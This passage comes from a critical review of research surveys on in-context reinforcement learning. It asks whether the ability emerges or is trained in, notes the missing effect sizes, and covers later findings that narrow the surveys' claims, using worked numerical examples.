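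The other two are more recent. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* traces the research that led to DeepMind's AdA. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues in October 2026, is a textbook for a graduate course on language models that act. It covers in-context reinforcement learning in about two pages of a chapter on advanced architectures.

| Survey | Date | Main subject | Can weights change during the task? |
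|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 2023, journal version 2025 | Learning a reinforcement learning algorithm | In some methods |
| Dong and colleagues | 2023, revised 2024 | Learning from examples in the prompt | No |
| Moeini and colleagues | February 2025 | Learning from interaction in the context | No |
| *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* | February 2026 | The path to AdA | In some methods |
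| Run and Ding | July 2026 | In-context learning in changing tasks | No |
| van Duijn and colleagues | October 2026 | Language models that act | In some methods |

The surveys also differ on which part of a system learns. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds the model's prompts and handles its answers. Run and Ding likewise separate the model that makes decisions from the process that selects its context. This distinction affects how to interpret the label-learning experiments by Monea and colleagues, where the models improved only after a program had removed their wrong answers from the prompt. The system as a whole learned from the rewards, partly because the program filtered the prompt.

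### What the main survey documents and what it leaves open

The most useful part of Moeini and colleagues' survey is its overview of methods and benchmarks. They separate supervised from reinforcement pretraining, describe what each system's context contains, and explain what kind of generalisation each benchmark requires. A new goal square in Dark Room and an entirely new game in Procgen are both "unseen tasks", but the new game requires much broader generalisation.

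The surveys also collect practical lessons about network design. Most systems use transformers, though some use state space models, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the history. A system called ReLIC gives its transformer "sinks", learned entries that it can attend to when nothing in the record is relevant. The sinks made training faster and more stable when a robot had to process a long stream of mostly uninformative observations.

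The central hypothesis in Moeini and colleagues' survey is that a frozen network improves because its forward pass carries out a reinforcement learning algorithm. Four months later, Song and colleagues called this "the only plausible hypothesis", arguing that the bandit test with reversed rewards had ruled out memorisation of the training tasks. But a few training bandits already followed the reversed pattern, and even a network that had memorised nothing could have inferred what kind of task it faced and combined behaviour learned on several other tasks.

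Amir Moeini, Rohan Chandra and Shangtong Zhang co-wrote both the survey and the paper by Song and colleagues, which is the main one to claim that ordinary language models have this ability. Zhang also co-wrote the paper on temporal-difference learning in transformers, one of the survey's main pieces of evidence that such algorithms can arise in training. Such overlap is common in a small field, but agreement among these papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

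Moeini and colleagues leave several questions open:

- **Generalisation.** They don't establish why recent systems generalise better than earlier ones. The newer systems differ in training tasks, network size and training method all at once.
- **Robots.** They ask whether the ability will appear in robot models trained on internet-scale data, and whether it could help robots cope with the differences between a simulator and the real world.
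- **Several agents.** An agent may have to adapt to teammates or opponents it has never met, which earlier systems had managed only in small problems. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a proof that transformers can represent suitable learning algorithms, but this doesn't show that training would find them.

Run and Ding's later survey leaves out multi-agent adaptation and work specific to robotics, so it doesn't fill the last two gaps. MAGE has since trained language models to adapt to opponents over several episodes.

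### Does the ability emerge, or do researchers train it in?

In the introduction to their bandit study, Krishnamurthy and colleagues wrote that earlier transformers had learned in context after being "explicitly trained to produce this behavior", using data from reinforcement learning agents or experts. They added that such training is laborious and expensive, and may work only for particular tasks. Moeini and colleagues replied that the claim about explicit training might be true of supervised pretraining but "clearly does not hold for reinforcement pretraining". In reinforcement pretraining, the network is trained only to produce good actions or good value estimates, and it learns to run a learning algorithm because that is a good way to produce them. They conclude that the ability "truly emerges".

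The reply is right that nobody shows RL² how to learn. But the training objective still favours learning. Beck and colleagues write the general objective of meta-reinforcement learning, in slightly simplified notation, as

E [ Σₙ G(τₙ) ], with n running from K + 1 to H,

where G(τₙ) is the discounted reward of episode n, H is the number of episodes in a trial, and K is the number of free episodes at the start whose rewards don't count. In RL², K is 0, so every episode counts.

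Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and an agent opens one door in each of a trial's ten episodes. The prize door is chosen at random at the start of each trial and stays the same throughout it. On average, an agent that ignores its history finds the prize five times per trial, while one that remembers the first result finds it 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 times. Learning from context therefore raises the second agent's score on the objective by 4.5 prizes per trial.

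This advantage comes from how researchers set up the training. If the prize were behind the left door in every trial, an agent could earn all ten prizes by always going left, and would gain nothing from reading its history. If the program erased the agent's memory after each episode, the agent couldn't use what it had found. Researchers vary the tasks, preserve the memory and add up the rewards because they want the network to learn within a trial. They train the network to improve, and its method for doing so emerges from the training.

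The division between supervised and reinforcement pretraining therefore doesn't match the division between trained and emergent behaviour:

| Training | Does it favour learning from the context? | Does it provide a learning method to imitate? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | Yes | Yes, the source agent's |
| DPT | Yes | No, only the best actions |
| RL² | Yes | No |
| Value prediction across many tasks | Yes | No |
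| Predicting ordinary text | Only incidentally | Occasionally, if the text describes one |

DPT, which uses supervised pretraining, is awkward for both sides. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite it as an example, but its labels contain no exploration to imitate. Moeini and colleagues may therefore have conceded too much by allowing that the objection might hold for supervised pretraining.

The best evidence for an emergent method comes from the small transformers whose weights came to match temporal-difference learning. Moeini and colleagues also cite a proof that, in a network with a single layer of linear attention, the weights that minimise a stand-in for regret implement Follow-the-Regularized-Leader. This standard algorithm favours the actions with the best record, with a penalty that keeps it from committing too strongly. The match with a known algorithm is more informative than the low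 regret, which the network was trained to achieve. They acknowledge that these analyses use simplified networks and training, and that explaining the process in realistic ones remains an open problem.

None of this answers Krishnamurthy and colleagues' question, which was whether general-purpose language models explore after standard training. They compared such exploration to few-shot learning, which appeared in large language models without explicit training for it. Their remark named three papers, all of which used supervised pretraining, and they made no claim about RL².

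By that standard, the relevant evidence comes from prompted language models. Codex's results on toy tasks and the learning signals inside Llama 3 suggest that some of the ability arises from general training. The evidence is weaker for exploration, which Lin and colleagues still described in February 2026 as often brittle or inconsistent without targeted training. The question is also becoming harder to test because developers now routinely train language models with reinforcement learning, so a new model that explores well may have learned to do so from tasks that rewarded exploration.

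### Lists of successes without effect sizes

Moeini and colleagues' narrative survey describes studies but doesn't combine their results into an overall estimate. For Dark Room, Watermaze and MuJoCo, they list the papers whose methods generalised "to different degrees" but don't give the degrees. The survey shows that generalisation is possible, but not how strong it usually is or how often similar attempts fail.

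A meta-analysis would weight each result by its precision:

pooled effect = Σ(dᵢ / sᵢ²) / Σ(1 / sᵢ²),

where dᵢ is the improvement in study i and sᵢ is its standard error. Suppose one study finds a gain of 20 points with a standard error of 10, and another finds 5 points with a standard error of 2.5. The simple average is 12.5, but the pooled effect is 5.9, because the second study is much more precise. A list of successes would count the two equally.

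Pooling the studies' results would be difficult because they use different reward scales, training budgets and numbers of attempts, and some, such as DeepMind's single-seed comparisons of AdA, don't provide a usable standard error. Even if someone could calculate a single overall figure, it might not mean much.

For their survey, Dong and colleagues reran three methods of choosing examples for a prompt, using the same four language models and five datasets. With GPT-2, a method based on how compactly the examples let the model encode the answer averaged 54.4, compared with 49.5 for picking the examples most similar to the question. With Llama 3, picking similar examples scored slightly higher, at 71.5 compared with 70.9. The comparison is small, but it shows that the best method depends on the model, which would be hard to see from the original papers. None of these surveys includes a similar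 comparison of the main methods of in-context reinforcement learning.

The main survey also contradicts itself about AdA. In the section on benchmarks, Moeini and colleagues attribute AdA's results to "large-scale supervised pretraining", but their table of methods lists Muesli, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The table is right, since AdA learned from reward. The confusion may have arisen because the largest version imitated a smaller agent during the first part of its training. The error matters because AdA is one of the strongest examples of reinforcement pretraining, which Moeini and colleagues defend in their reply about emergence.

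### Claims that later work has narrowed

Moeini and colleagues report that DPT efficiently carries out posterior sampling "under specific conditions", but Chen and colleagues found that trained networks fail tests that any posterior sampler must pass. Chen and colleagues define a posterior sampler as any agent whose choices match those of drawing a possible task from its current beliefs and then following a fixed rule for that task. This includes Thompson sampling, but the failures are also evidence against other kinds of posterior sampling.

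The extension to ordinary language models is also narrower now, because Kwon and colleagues found that the reward had little effect in several tasks where past attempts helped. However, the survey's account of Meta-World is now too pessimistic, because METTA has had some success on held-out tasks.

Beck and colleagues were pessimistic about broad families of tasks. They cite a theoretical bound on the number of training tasks needed for nearly optimal learning, and this bound grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If ten values were enough to cover each independent factor, one factor would need ten training tasks and six would need a million. This helps explain why early methods worked best when only a goal or a speed changed. AdA and ORBIT suggest that networks can learn usefully well beyond these narrow families, but neither comes close to showing the optimal learning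 that the bound concerns.

Run and Ding question a more basic assumption, that more experience in the context is always better evidence. They define the value of an item c in the context C as

E [ Q(s, a | C) − Q(s, a | C without c) ],

where Q is the expected future reward of the model's choice. The value is negative if the model would do better without the item.

Suppose the record contains 50 presses of each of two buttons, with 40 wins for blue and 10 for green. The payout rates then swap, so blue pays 20% of the time and green 80%. An agent that picks the button with the highest average over the whole record keeps pressing blue, because even after 50 more presses blue's expected average is (40 + 10) / 100 = 0.5, compared with 0.2 for green. An agent that uses only the last ten presses of each button would expect about 0.2 from blue after ten more presses, and would soon try green again.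 The old results are accurate but now lead to worse choices, though they would be useful again if the rates swapped back.

A network can therefore do well on thousands of new but unchanging tasks and still fail when one of them changes. Run and Ding recommend measuring how far performance drops after a change, how quickly it recovers, and whether the agent can reuse old experience when earlier conditions return. The Frozen Lake experiment, in which Llama recovered after the map changed without warning, tested the first two.
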